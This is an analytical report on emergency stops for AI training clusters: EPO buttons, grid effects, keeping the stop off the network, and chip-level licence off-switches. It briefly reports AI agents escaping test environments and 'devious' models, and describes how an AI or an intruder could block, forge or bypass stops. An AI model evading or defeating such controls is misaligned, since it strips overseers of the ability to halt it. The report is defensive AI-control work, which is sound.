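Many computer rooms already have an emergency power-off (EPO) button, usually red and near an exit. Pressing it trips the breakers for the whole room at once, including the supply from the UPS. It is meant mainly for fires, when firefighters need to know that the equipment around them is no longer live.

In the United States the requirement comes from Article 645 of the National Electrical Code (NEC), a model code that states and cities adopt as law. A room that follows the article needs a way to disconnect all its electronic equipment, or all the equipment in a designated zone, and a similar way to disconnect its dedicated air conditioning. The controls must be where authorised staff and firefighters can reach them during a fire. They must also disconnect any UPS in the room and separate its batteries from the equipment.

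Article 645 is optional, however. Computer rooms that meet its conditions, such as having the disconnect, can follow looser wiring rules, but an operator who wires a room under the code's general chapters does not need the button. The article also exempts some critical facilities from having a remote control for the disconnect if they meet conditions that include an approved procedure for cutting the power and qualified staff who are always available to guide firefighters. A large AI site in the United States may therefore have no EPO button.

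Operators have good reason to avoid the buttons, because people press them by accident. In January 2005 somebody pressed one at a shared data centre in Seattle, and the blogging service LiveJournal went offline for about a day. Its founder, Brad Fitzpatrick, reported that staff had to repair databases because some drives had confirmed data as saved before it was on the disk. In the same way, a power cut could corrupt a checkpoint that a training cluster was writing, although the previous checkpoint should survive.

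An EPO button is a useful model for a physical stop, but an ordinary one falls short of the order above. It covers a single room, and in a room wired under Article 645 it may shut off the air conditioning along with the computers. Stopping the air makes sense in a fire, because moving air spreads smoke, but it is unhelpful when the aim is to stop the chips and leave everything else intact. Pressing the button also doesn't lock anything, so the next person with access can reset it. An operator could keep the hard-wired trip circuit, give it a cover and a key, separate it from the cooling, and add locks at the breakers. The cover and key would prevent most accidental presses, but they would add a few seconds and the risk that nobody can find the key.

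### What happens on the grid

Even a stop that works as intended at the site can disturb the grid that supplies it. Generation on a grid has to match demand from moment to moment. When a large load disappears, the generators briefly produce more than consumers use, and the frequency rises above its normal 60 hertz (Hz). The voltage also rises because less power is flowing through the lines.

The Virginia event of July 2024 began when a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt (kV) line. Automatic equipment tried three times from each end to put the line back into service, causing six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted at most 66 milliseconds. Most of the load left the grid in one step because many data centres had controls that count such disturbances and typically switch the site to backup power after three within a minute. The site then stays on backup power until somebody switches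 it back by hand.

According to NERC, the frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and returned to normal in about four minutes. The voltage rose to 7% above nominal, and operators had to bring it down by switching off capacitor banks, which raise the voltage. Neither change threatened the grid, but NERC was concerned because operators had planned for the sudden loss of large power stations and had never had to plan for the loss of so much demand.

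A larger event followed on 22 July 2026 in the same part of Virginia. PJM, which operates the grid there and in a dozen other states, reports that 2,970 MW of data-centre load dropped off the grid after a line failed. The voltage then jumped, which caused data centres with a further 1,099 MW of load to drop off. Total demand fell by about 3,800 MW, somewhat less than the sum of the two losses. PJM brought generation and demand back within its limits in nine minutes, when the standards allow 30, and the grid suffered no significant harm.

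These events suggest that a large grid can absorb an unannounced stop at a single gigawatt site. New Carlisle's 1,037 MW would have been about 1% of PJM's demand that morning, which was about 100,000 MW, and PJM recovered from the loss of nearly four times as much. On a separate grid with a demand of 5,000 MW, the same stop would remove a fifth of the load. The most worrying case for a large grid is a single order that stops several neighbouring sites at once. The second wave in 2026 was more than a third the size of the first, so such an order could also cause data centres outside its scope to switch to backup power.

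The people who carry out the stop may not notice any of this. The trade publication POWER Magazine points out that the effects on the grid do not appear as a problem in a data centre's own event log. It adds that generators already at minimum output cannot go lower to compensate. The site's staff generally do not know whether generators are at that minimum on a given night, though the grid operator does.

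If the site phones the grid operator only as the breakers open, the call comes too late to help with the first moments. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) describes load reductions that happen in seconds, "leaving little or no room for real-time responses". Advance planning would help more. The site could agree with the grid operator to open its breakers in blocks, for instance ten blocks of 100 MW at 30-second intervals, which would take four and a half minutes. During an attack, that delay is tolerable if the staff have already cut the external links and can shut off the most dangerous halls first. If they can't wait, they can still open all the breakers at once, and the grid operator will at least have studied the effects beforehand.

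NERC has since asked grid companies to make much of the necessary preparation, though with accidental disconnections in mind. Its alert of 4 May, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), lists seven actions. Planners should find out how quickly each site can raise and lower its demand, and study what happens if customers suddenly drop their load. New sites should, where possible, be tested at full load and at no load, which would come close to rehearsing a stop. Grid operators should also set up direct communication with the sites. The alert is not binding, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it. NERC issued it after an earlier alert revealed that grid companies generally lacked procedures for such loads.

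On 16 July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity in the United States, ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards by the end of the year. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reported in October that the standards would apply to computing loads of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kV or above. That would include every site in this report's ranking of the largest. NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). PJM's proposal includes rules for riding through disturbances, which are meant to prevent a repeat of the events of 22 July, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*.

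Ride-through rules require a data centre to stay connected to the grid during a brief disturbance. A physical stop, which disconnects the chips on purpose, is compatible with these rules if it has its own circuit. If an operator instead builds the stop into the automatic protection settings, a grid company could later ask for changes to those settings that disable the stop.

### Restoring the power

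Restoring power to a data centre can do more damage than cutting it. On 27 May 2017 British Airways lost power at a data centre near Heathrow. Willie Walsh, then chief executive of the airline's parent company IAG, said that an engineer had disconnected a power supply and that the major damage came from a surge when the power returned. The airline cancelled hundreds of flights over a holiday weekend, affecting about 75,000 passengers, and IAG put the cost at about £58 million. The company gave few technical details, so its account supports the general warning about uncontrolled restarts more than any particular explanation of the failure.

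Restoring power to a large cluster can also cause problems for the grid. Thousands of power supplies draw a burst of current when they come on together, and a gigawatt of returning demand needs a gigawatt of extra generation. The 2024 reconnection went smoothly, but NERC warned that the next one might not, and advised grid operators to agree with large customers on how fast they may reconnect. At 20 MW a minute, a 1,000 MW site would take 50 minutes to return to full load. Egan and Choi (2026), engineers at PJM, note that FERC asked in June whether PJM's rules need new requirements on this point.

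Software can also restart the run before anyone has decided to resume it. Administrators often configure servers to turn on when power returns, so that the servers recover from outages without help. The scheduler may then restart an unfinished job from its last checkpoint. An electrician who closes a breaker just to test a repair could therefore restart part of the run.

To prevent this, the staff should disable the scheduler's automatic restarts and leave the external links unplugged while they restore the power. They can then switch on storage and the internal network, check the data, and bring up the servers in batches at the agreed rate. They should restart the training job last, and only after whoever has the authority to permit a restart has done so. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found that none fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when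 operation may resume. Until the law covers these points, each site has to cover them in its own written procedure.

### What survives the stop, and who else loses work

Cutting the power leaves the stored model intact, because disks keep their contents without electricity. The last checkpoint may also be in another building whose power is still on. Locking the breakers prevents that site from using the checkpoint, but somebody could still carry the drives away or copy the data through a link the staff missed. The holder could post a guard at the storage hall. Erasing the checkpoints would go further, but it would destroy the developer's property and much of the evidence, and it would not affect copies elsewhere.

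A site-level stop limits training much more than it limits use of the finished model. A developer who lost the cluster would need a comparable one to continue training at the same speed. Running the largest Llama 3 model takes far less hardware. Its 810 gigabytes fit into the combined memory of two servers with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs each. If a copy has already left the site, almost any data centre could run it.

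To stop such copies, Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing a rogue system to its hardware, for instance through its internet address, and shutting that hardware down. For a system that has spread to personal computers, their ideas for further research include shutting down parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic pulse weapons to disable electronics over a wide area. These measures would harm far more people than cutting the power at one site, which is a strong reason to cut it before a dangerous model can spread beyond that site.

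Cutting the power to a shared site also affects its other customers, some more seriously than others. Another developer's training job may lose only half an hour of progress, plus the time until the power returns. A hospital's records or an airline's booking system may become unavailable unless the customer has paid for a second site that can take over.

How much harm a stop does to other customers depends largely on how the operator has arranged the building. If a large training job has its own halls and breakers, the staff can stop it and leave other customers' work running. Cloud providers often place work wherever chips are free, which uses the equipment efficiently but can put several customers behind one breaker. The staff would then have to check an up-to-date list of whose work each breaker feeds before cutting the power, or cut it without knowing which customers they would affect.

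## Why the stop is kept off the network

The motors that let staff open and close large breakers from a control room work within seconds at any hour, even with nobody on site. The case for a stop without such a connection rests on four premises:

1. A device that obeys network commands obeys whoever controls the network.
2. Intruders, faulty software or the AI system that somebody is trying to stop may gain that control.
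3. A wrongful stop is costly, and so is a blocked one.
4. A device worked by hand removes the attacker's path and keeps the function.

If all four hold, the stop of last resort should be a physical one.

### Checking who sent the command

The first premise is too simple. A breaker's controller can ignore any command that lacks a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. An intruder who controls the network but lacks the key then can't operate the breaker, although they could still block legitimate commands by cutting the connection. More accurately, the device obeys whoever can pass its checks or get around them.

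Administrators use baseboard management controllers to switch servers on and off remotely. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC, one of the most widely used firmware packages for these controllers, that let attackers bypass the credential check and take full control. On 25 June the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025) added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. It was the first flaw in a management controller to enter the catalogue, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*.

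NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, gives 16 July 2025 as the deadline for a fix. That deadline applied only to federal civilian agencies. CISA urged everyone else to fix listed flaws promptly, but its directive did not require the owner of a private training cluster to do so.

Eclypsium warns that an intruder could force thousands of servers to restart repeatedly, and that staff could end this only by physical intervention. Training would stop when nobody wanted it to, and administrators could no longer rely on the management network to switch the servers off. Eclypsium sells protection against such attacks, and CISA's notice names no victims and describes no damage, so it is unclear how far any attacker has gone. But CISA confirms the only fact the premise depends on, which is that attackers got past the checks on a device that can switch servers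 off.

### Intruders, faults and the AI system itself

Attackers have also reached equipment whose only purpose is to stop a dangerous process. Petrochemical plants have a safety instrumented system in addition to the controls that run production. Industrial Cyber's *TRITON malware ‘will likely continue’ threatening ICS systems, global critical infrastructure sector* describes the system's parts as sensors, logic solvers (small computers that compare the readings with set limits) and final control elements such as valves. Together they bring the plant to a safe state when a reading passes its limit.

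In June and August 2017, intruders attacked the safety controllers of a plant in the Middle East with malware called Triton. They moved through the company's office and plant networks to the safety system and gained complete remote control of it, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). The US government attributes the malware to a research institute that the Russian government controls.

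Bugs in the malware exposed the attack. They caused an anomaly that several controllers detected, and the plant shut down automatically. Investigators looking into the shutdown then found the intruders. Without the bugs, the intruders might have left the plant running with a safety system that would not act in an emergency, which the FBI says could have led to deaths.

Triton is strong evidence that a skilled attacker can reach a safety system through a network. But it involved one plant, one model of controller and a state-backed group with unusual resources, so it is little guide to how often this happens. The controller's manufacturer, Schneider Electric, released a corrected version in June 2018. Four years later, the FBI warned that older versions were still in use and that a similar attack could work against other manufacturers' safety systems. The case also gives some support to automatic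 protection, since the controllers shut the plant down without anyone having to notice the problem.

OpenAI's December 2024 outage shows that an operator can lose control without being attacked. A faulty change to the software that operates a site's breakers could open them all, or make them ignore a command to open.

The AI system is the newest of the three candidates. During 2026, AI agents under test left their test environments and reached outside computers. Guo and Tomlinson count autonomous agents among a data centre's insiders, alongside employees and contractors, because they act on their own from within it. An agent would have to go further to take over a building's power controls, but those controls may not be hard to attack. *Securing the Stack* (American Security Project, 2026) reports that CISA's test teams have repeatedly found exploitable weaknesses in industrial control environments,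 and that control software with known vulnerabilities is still widely used. These findings cover industry in general, so a new AI site with careful engineers could be much better protected.

Richard Ho had the same worry when he called for hardware kill switches at the AI Infra Summit in Santa Clara, as Gülen reported in *OpenAI hardware chief calls for kill switches to counter devious AI models* (2025). He warned the audience that "the models are really devious", though he did not claim that pulling the plug no longer worked. According to TechRadar, OpenAI also proposed secure execution paths in processors and AI chips, and telemetry to detect abnormal behaviour.

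Ho's remarks are a reason to distrust software, but not necessarily a reason to prefer a hand-operated device. A switch inside a chip may still take its command from a network, and anyone who can forge that command can use the switch. Chip-level shutdown therefore needs its own assessment.

### The costs of a wrongful stop and a blocked one

A wrongful stop leaves chips idle and may interrupt other customers. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *Design of Instrumentation and Control Systems for Nuclear Power Plants*, needless shutdowns also stress equipment, can make other safety actions necessary, and erode operators' confidence, so that they may later disregard a valid signal. If a site's breakers tripped every month for no reason, its staff would probably hesitate when the order was real, and the stop could fail.

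Deliberate misuse can do more harm than a random fault because an intruder can choose when to act. The American Security Project warns that attackers who manipulate how a single data centre schedules work could make its demand jump or fall by more than 100 MW, which might set off failures on the surrounding grid. Someone who controlled the breakers could cause a larger drop at an hour when the grid could not easily absorb it.

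The harm from a blocked stop is harder to estimate. In a chemical plant, it is an explosion or a toxic release, and engineers can calculate roughly how bad that would be. In a training run, the harm depends on what the model can do, and experts disagree widely about that. Someone who thinks that no training run could ever be dangerous will see little reason for a physical device. But a blocked stop can do harm without leading to a catastrophe. If agents in a cluster are breaking into other companies' computers, every hour in which nobody can stop them adds to the damage.

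A networked stop can be triggered wrongly or blocked when it is needed. If the breaker opens on command, an intruder can forge the command to cause a wrongful stop or block it to prevent a real one. If the breaker opens when a regular signal fails to arrive, an intruder can cut the connection to cause a wrongful stop or imitate the signal to prevent a real one. Strong cryptography makes forgery difficult in both designs, but it can't guarantee that a message gets through, so changing the design only changes which error an intruder can cause by cutting the connection.

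### How nuclear and process plants separate protection from control

Nuclear plant designers faced the same choice decades ago. A reactor has control systems that regulate it in normal operation and a protection system that acts when conditions become unsafe. The international requirement, which the IAEA quotes in its guide, is to prevent interference between them "by means of separation, by avoiding interconnections or by suitable functional independence". A system is functionally independent of another if it can complete its task whatever the other does and without any signal or data from it. A training cluster's stop would be functionally independent if it still worked when an attacker controlled every server, the scheduler and the whole management network.

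The nuclear rules allow plant operators to connect monitoring equipment of a lower safety class to the protection system if someone has shown that the equipment cannot disturb it. Data often leave the protection system over a one-way link, which has only a transmitter at the protected end and only a receiver at the other. An intruder at the receiving end therefore cannot send anything back, whatever the software does.

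The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) takes a similar view. Its December 2025 draft, *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems*, mentions a hardware-based one-way device as one acceptable way to keep intruders from reaching safety systems electronically. Because this is guidance, a plant may use another method if it can justify it.

After Triton, the FBI gave process plants much the same advice. Safety systems should always be on isolated networks, and any application that needs their data should receive it through a one-way gateway. Controllers should be kept in locked cabinets, and engineers should never connect the workstations that program them to any other network. The FBI also recommends regular audits of the physical keys that set a controller's operating mode, and an alarm whenever a controller is in programming mode. Even a well-isolated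 safety system therefore depends on people handling keys properly.

Other nuclear rules cover protective actions started by hand, including a 1973 guide from the US Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors. The AEC took its conditions from an engineering standard. Operators must be able to start each protective action manually at the level of the whole system, no single failure may prevent them from doing so, and the manual start must depend on a minimum of equipment. The IAEA adds that the manual signal should enter as close as practicable to the final device.

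These conditions apply to a data centre's breakers. A stop button may send its signal to a digital relay, a small computer that decides when to trip the breaker. If engineers can change the relay's settings over the site network, an intruder who alters those settings can disable the button without going near it. Wiring the button straight to the coil that trips the breaker avoids this problem. A button whose signal passes through a networked computer is not a physical stop, even if it is on the wall of the electrical room.

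The IAEA also recommends that a protective action, once started, run to completion, and that equipment return to normal only after an operator takes a specific, deliberate action. The padlock on an open breaker serves this purpose.

### Why the nuclear rules don't favour a stop that works only by hand

The same rules that support separation also count against relying on people alone. The IAEA expects most protective functions to start automatically and wants a plant to justify every case in which only a person can act. The plant must show, among other things, that operators have clear information, written procedures, training and enough time. For new designs, the IAEA advises that operators should not need to act in the first 30 minutes of an accident the plant was designed to withstand. The NRC's *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions* (2008), a draft revision of the 1973 guide, also treats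 the manual control as an addition to systems that start automatically.

A data centre could have automatic protection without connecting its breakers to a network. For example, an engineer could wire a power meter directly to a breaker so that the breaker opens when a hall draws more than its permitted load. This would limit a cluster's size, but it wouldn't detect an attack on outside computers, because chips can draw the same power whether their work is harmless or not. Reactor designers can measure temperature and pressure, which indicate danger fairly directly, but the evidence at a training cluster is mostly in software logs that somebody has to interpret. Until there is a better measurement, stopping a cluster will have to depend more on a person's judgement than nuclear engineers would accept.

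A hand-operated stop can still cut the power, but it is somewhat slower than a networked one and has less reach when a training run occupies several buildings.

The physical device does less to prevent wrongful stops than the fourth premise suggests. As long as the scheduler and the management network can end a run, an intruder who controls either can cause a wrongful stop without touching the breakers. Keeping the breakers off the network prevents an intruder from causing a larger disruption by using the network to cut power to everything behind them. The main benefit of keeping them off the network is that an intruder can't use it to block or undo the last-resort stop.

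### Slow, absent, deceived or coerced people

Critics can object that a manual stop is too slow. A technician may need several minutes to reach the switch room, whereas OpenAI's Control Room needs at most 35 seconds to halt a job. For some dangers even one minute is too long, since a fast link can carry a copy of a large model off the site in about that time. A physical stop can't prevent this unless the site already limits what can leave it. In slower emergencies, it makes sense to trigger the networked stop and send someone to the breakers at the same time, in case the networked stop fails.

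Keeping someone at the stop at all times is mainly a matter of paying for enough staff. Each post takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and illness. Requiring two people to act together doubles that. Even several dozen staff would cost little next to the $300,000 an hour that idle chips cost in the earlier example of a 100,000-chip cluster, so a large developer has no good financial reason to leave the post empty.

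*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends appointing a point of contact who would be the only intermediary needed when a member of the technical staff requests a pause. Longer pauses would require increasingly senior approval. Someone who sees a danger could therefore get a short pause quickly, without having to persuade a committee. But if the contact cannot be reached and has no deputy, nobody can carry out the request.

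People can also be deceived. A caller who sounds like the chief executive might order a stop that nobody has authorised, or a technician might receive a forged message saying that the emergency is over. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes it as a significant challenge to check emergency response mechanisms against human error and exploitation by increasingly capable AI systems. Training and a return call to a known number would help, but no procedure can prevent every deception.

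An attacker who relies on deception has to deceive each person separately, whereas one who finds a flaw in a widely used controller may be able to exploit it on thousands of devices at once, with almost no effort for each attempt after the first. To block manual stops at ten sites, the attacker has to mislead staff at all ten, any of whom might become suspicious and warn the others. But if all the sites take their orders from one office, deceiving that office may be enough.

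Coercion may come from an employer as well as from a criminal. A technician who sees that something is wrong may not dare to stop a run worth more than they will earn in a lifetime. Perez describes a similar gap in US process plants, where federal rules assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators", but the worker best placed to notice the hazard has only a right to refuse dangerous work. How easily the person beside the device can act depends on the rules about who may order a stop and who is protected for making one, not on whether the device is off the network.

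### Physical access as a route of attack

If anyone in the room can operate the device, anyone who gets in can misuse it. The American Security Project cites industry surveys in which breaches by insiders are five times as frequent as breaches by outsiders, and notes that no US federal rule requires background checks for people with access to AI data centres. It also reports that opponents of AI have used homemade explosives against generators and other external equipment, and that Iranian drones struck three Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain on 1 March 2026.

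These dangers are a weaker objection than they seem when it comes to wrongful stops. A stop button adds little to the harm a saboteur in the electrical room can do, because he can already damage transformers or cut cables. The button may even reduce the harm if he uses it instead, since a breaker can be closed again within hours, while a burnt-out transformer may take months to replace. The button does make a stop easier for someone who would never set off a bomb, such as a resentful employee on a last shift.

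An insider could also block a stop physically, by disconnecting the wire between the button and the breaker or by adding a second supply that bypasses the breaker. Either change could go unnoticed for months if nobody tests the circuit. Regular inspections would find most such changes, and so would tests that actually open the breakers, perhaps one hall at a time during planned maintenance.

Locks and guards protect the device but also slow down the people who need it. The FBI's advice to keep controllers in locked cabinets suits equipment that engineers rarely touch, but an emergency stop needs a lock that the right person can open in seconds, in the dark, even when the building's electronic door system is down. If the door to the switch room opens only with a card that a networked server checks, the stop still depends on the network, because an intruder who controls that server can keep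 the technician out.

### The alarm still travels by network

Technicians beside the breakers usually can't see what a model is doing. They learn of an emergency from a monitoring system or a telephone call, and both generally depend on a network. An intruder who blocks the alarm can therefore prevent a stop without touching the device or deceiving anyone.

This objection is more serious than the others because both the networked stop and the physical stop depend on the same alarm. Suppose the networked stop fails in 10% of emergencies and the physical stop in 20%. If the failures are independent, both stops fail in 2% of emergencies (0.1 × 0.2). Suppose also that in 5% of emergencies the alarm never arrives, so nobody tries either stop. The total failure rate rises to about 7% (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02), and most of it comes from the alarm. Even a perfect physical stop would reduce the total only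 to 5%.

A site can make the alarm harder to suppress without giving up the manual stop. Monitoring equipment could send it over a dedicated line, or the control room could confirm by radio every hour that all is well. If a confirmation did not arrive, the technician would call to ask why, and would open the breakers if nobody could give a satisfactory answer within a set time. An intruder would then have to fake a conversation every hour instead of blocking one message. The hourly confirmations would cause some false alarms, and over the years the staff might stop taking them seriously.

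### Orders, actuation and reports

A network can be used to order a stop, to operate it and to report that it has worked. Whether a stop should be "online" has a different answer for each of these uses, though people often treat them as one question.

| What the network carries | Example | Excluded for the last stop? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| An order to a person | A message tells the shift supervisor to open the breakers | No | Somebody forges or suppresses the message |
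| A command to a device | A signal makes a motor open or close a breaker | Yes | Whoever gains control of the network can operate or block the device |
| A report from a device | A sensor signals that the breaker is open | No, if the link is one-way | The report is false |

The argument applies only to operating the stop of last resort over a network. A developer can still use Control Room, the scheduler and the management network for everyday purposes. The holder can also be reached by phone or email, so a government or the developer's head office can send the order remotely, as long as a person at the site operates the device.

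Sending the stop order over the network is safe only if the person who opens the breakers has a real chance to check it. If staff must open the breakers within a minute of any message, without asking questions, anyone who can forge a message effectively controls the breakers. If staff must first decide whether the emergency is real, they may take too long or decide wrongly. Calling a known number to confirm the order is a reasonable compromise, because it verifies the sender without requiring a technician to judge the danger.

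Reporting over a network is useful because the person who gave the order is probably elsewhere and needs to know that someone has carried it out. The transmitter-only link from nuclear practice suits this well. The danger comes from ordinary equipment that sends reports and accepts commands or software updates over the same cable. If a breaker's status sensor is part of its networked controller, connecting the sensor to the network also connects the breaker.

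An intruder could also falsify the report to make a running cluster appear to be shut down. Measuring something that the site's computers do not control would guard against this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that outsiders could use a data centre's power draw, combined with knowledge of its on-site generation, and perhaps thermal imaging, to confirm that it is unplugged. If the site has switched off only some of its chips, cameras or inspectors could check those.

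A meter may also be able to show what kind of work is still running. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a data centre that runs both training and inference. It finds that a passive power meter outside the operator's control could detect synchronous training if it took at least two readings a second, and that hiding the training from it would be expensive. These results come from a model, and a real site with batteries and other customers might be harder to monitor. Such a meter could still reveal that a supposedly paused run had resumed. Because it only measures, an intruder who took it over could falsify its readings but could not use it to switch the cluster on or off.

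## Remote shutdown through the chips, and single points of failure

A physical stop fails if the staff refuse to use it, if the host state forbids them to, or if nobody outside knows where the cluster is. The main rival design puts the stop inside the chips. Each chip works only while it has a valid licence, which is a digitally signed permission that expires. An authority can stop the chips by issuing no more licences, without needing access to the building. The operator can't avoid the stop by disconnecting the chips from the network, because a chip that receives no new licence stops when its current one expires.

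### How a chip can require a licence

Intel's On Demand scheme lets customers activate extra features of some Xeon server processors after buying them, through an update to the firmware, the low-level software that runs a chip. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) cite this as a precedent for "offline licensing" of AI chips. One co-author works for PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development.

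In one proposal, a regulator or treaty body issues each chip a licence for a set amount of computation, and the chip's firmware counts the operations it performs. When the licence runs out, the chip shuts down or slows severely until the operator obtains a new one. The regulator can refuse to issue it, for example because the chip has moved to a prohibited country. Operators can load licences from a memory stick, so the scheme also works at sites without an internet connection. In a variant from RAND, chips without a licence run at 1% of their normal performance, so a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have the capacity of 1,000.

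Al Ramiah and colleagues think chipmakers could add such licensing to existing chips within a year, but they rate its resistance to tampering as low. All chips of one model run the same firmware, so a single flaw in the licence check could unlock all of them.

A sturdier design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), seals each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that supervises it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) considers one enclosure easier to harden than a whole chip surface, but calls the supervising processor a single point of failure. Nobody has published how much performance a chip would lose if all its data had to pass through this processor.

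Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, avoids relying on one component by spreading the check over thousands of small circuits, or security blocks, on each chip. Every block controls some simple function that the chip can't do without, such as a switch that sends data left or right. The process has six steps:

1. When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero and keeps its function switched off, so the chip can't compute correctly.
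2. The block generates a nonce, a random number that it will use only once.
3. A controller on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks and sends them to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
4. If the authoriser permits further use, it signs a licence for each nonce with its private key.
5. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the allowance rises by a set amount.
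6. Every operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block switches its function off again.

The nonce prevents an operator from reusing an old licence. The public key can verify signatures but not produce them, so an attacker who takes the chip apart finds no secret to steal. A well-timed laser pulse or voltage spike might make one block skip its check, but an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use only about 0.5% of the 80 billion on a chip like Nvidia's H100.

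Scaling the design up to a cluster puts more strain on the authoriser than on the chips. With 10,000 blocks on each of 100,000 chips, one renewal takes a billion licences. At 64 bytes per signature, that is 64 gigabytes, which still fits on a portable drive. If licences are renewed daily, the authoriser has to sign about 11,600 a second, so the private key must be in machines that sign automatically around the clock rather than locked in a vault and used only occasionally. Petrie recommends hardware security modules, hardened devices that sign without revealing the key, but an intruder who controlled the computers around such a module might get it to sign false licences without seeing the key.

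### What exists and what is only designed

Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, sorts 20 ways of governing AI through hardware into four levels of readiness. "Currently deployable" means that working prototypes or products exist. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research, those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear route to being built. Five of the 20 matter most for stopping a cluster:

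| Mechanism | Rating | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | Currently deployable | No technical obstacle, but it takes many people |
| Remote checks using security features already in chips | Near-term | The H100 has some, built for cloud customers rather than regulators |
| Off-switches embedded in chips | Requires R&D | Published designs only |
| Remote slowing or disabling of chips | Requires R&D; politically speculative | Parts of the technology exist |
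| Joint control of training runs by several key holders | Speculative | No prototype |

The ratings are Ansari's own reading of the published literature, and they take the more cautious view where sources disagreed. A chipmaker or an intelligence agency may secretly be further ahead. But neither the FlexHEG nor Petrie's security block has yet been built as a chip that anyone could attack in a laboratory. Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for a block that also protects against attackers who deduce secrets from a chip's power use or disturb its voltage.

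Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that developing licensed chips would take 18 months to four years, and that getting enough of them into use would take another four years. If work began in early 2027, the chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and 2035. A mandate for such chips works only while a few companies make all the advanced ones, and Ansari expects that leverage to weaken between about 2032 and 2036. The schedule therefore leaves almost no slack. Embedded off-switches won't be available in 2027, but a government that wants to be able to stop a cluster that year can use breakers, locks and trained staff.

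### Speed, reach and a host that refuses to act

A remote command that tells chips to stop at once could halt sites on three continents within seconds, faster than a technician could get to the breakers. An expiring licence doesn't have this advantage, because chips can keep running until it expires. Petrie suggests making each licence valid for days, so that a broken connection doesn't stop legitimate work. He chose licences because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips that are shielded, offline and in an unknown place.

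That safety margin also delays the stop. If a cluster has to be able to survive two days without contact, its chips must always have at least two days' allowance left, so they will keep working for at least two days after the authoriser decides to stop them. Shorter licences would reduce the delay, but if licences lasted only an hour, anyone who could interrupt the connection for an hour could stop the cluster. Even a daily licence is too slow to stop an attack on outside computers, though it is fast enough to stop a training run that needs several more months.

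Reach is a stronger advantage. A run that occupies four buildings in two countries needs a physical stop in each building, whereas withholding licences affects all the chips wherever they are. This includes chips at unknown sites, where no public body could post a technician. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page from an AI safety group, puts the number of chips smuggled to China in 2024 at about 140,000, enough for a very large cluster.

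The strongest argument for the chip-based design is that a host government may refuse to act. It may protect a project because it owns it or wants the revenue, and forbid site staff to touch the breakers. An outside authority could still let the chips' licences expire. However, that government would have physical possession of the chips and perhaps its own laboratories. Ansari thinks it could alter individual circuits with an ion beam but could hardly do so thousands of times. To unlock 100,000 of Petrie's chips this way, it would have to disable most of a billion blocks. The greater danger, in Ansari's view, is a hidden flaw that somebody inserts during design or manufacturing, because every chip in the series would then have it.

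Remote shutdown also can't reach chips that left the factory without security blocks, which will work for as long as their owners keep them running. A determined developer could train on these older chips for years after the first licensed ones appeared.

### What an attacker can do with the key

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rejects all of this. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that kill switches "create single points of failure" and would help hackers. It points out that Nvidia's GPUs are also used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars. It cites as a warning the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip designed to give the US government access to the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the government abandoned it.

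Nvidia has a commercial interest in this position, because foreign customers may hesitate to buy a chip that somebody in Washington can switch off. That is a reason to check its argument, but much of it is sound. Petrie's thousands of blocks remove the single point of failure from the chip, but the authoriser's key remains one because every block depends on it.

An attacker who copies the key can sign licences and keep chips running against the authoriser's will, so a stop fails, but he can't use the copy to stop anyone's chips. Destroying every copy of the key would instead cause an unwanted stop. Petrie notes that the chips would then be disabled permanently, whereas staff can close a wrongly opened breaker again within hours.

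Petrie would guard against the key's destruction by keeping encrypted backups in several places, but each backup is one more thing to steal. He would also use different keys for different batches of chips, so that a stolen key affects only one batch. The manufacturer wires the public key into the circuit, so the owner can't simply replace a stolen key.

The comparison with the Clipper Chip is weaker. Anyone with Clipper's keys could read other people's messages, while a licence key only permits chips to run and reveals nothing about their work. Nvidia's objection is also to controls that operate without the user's knowledge and consent. A licence disclosed in the sales contract and examined by outside experts is not secret, though a customer with no other supplier may feel they had little choice but to consent. The use of GPUs in medical scanners and cars is a fair objection to putting an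 off-switch in every GPU, but the manufacturer could leave it out of chips made for those products.

### Suspicion abroad and the Chip Security Act

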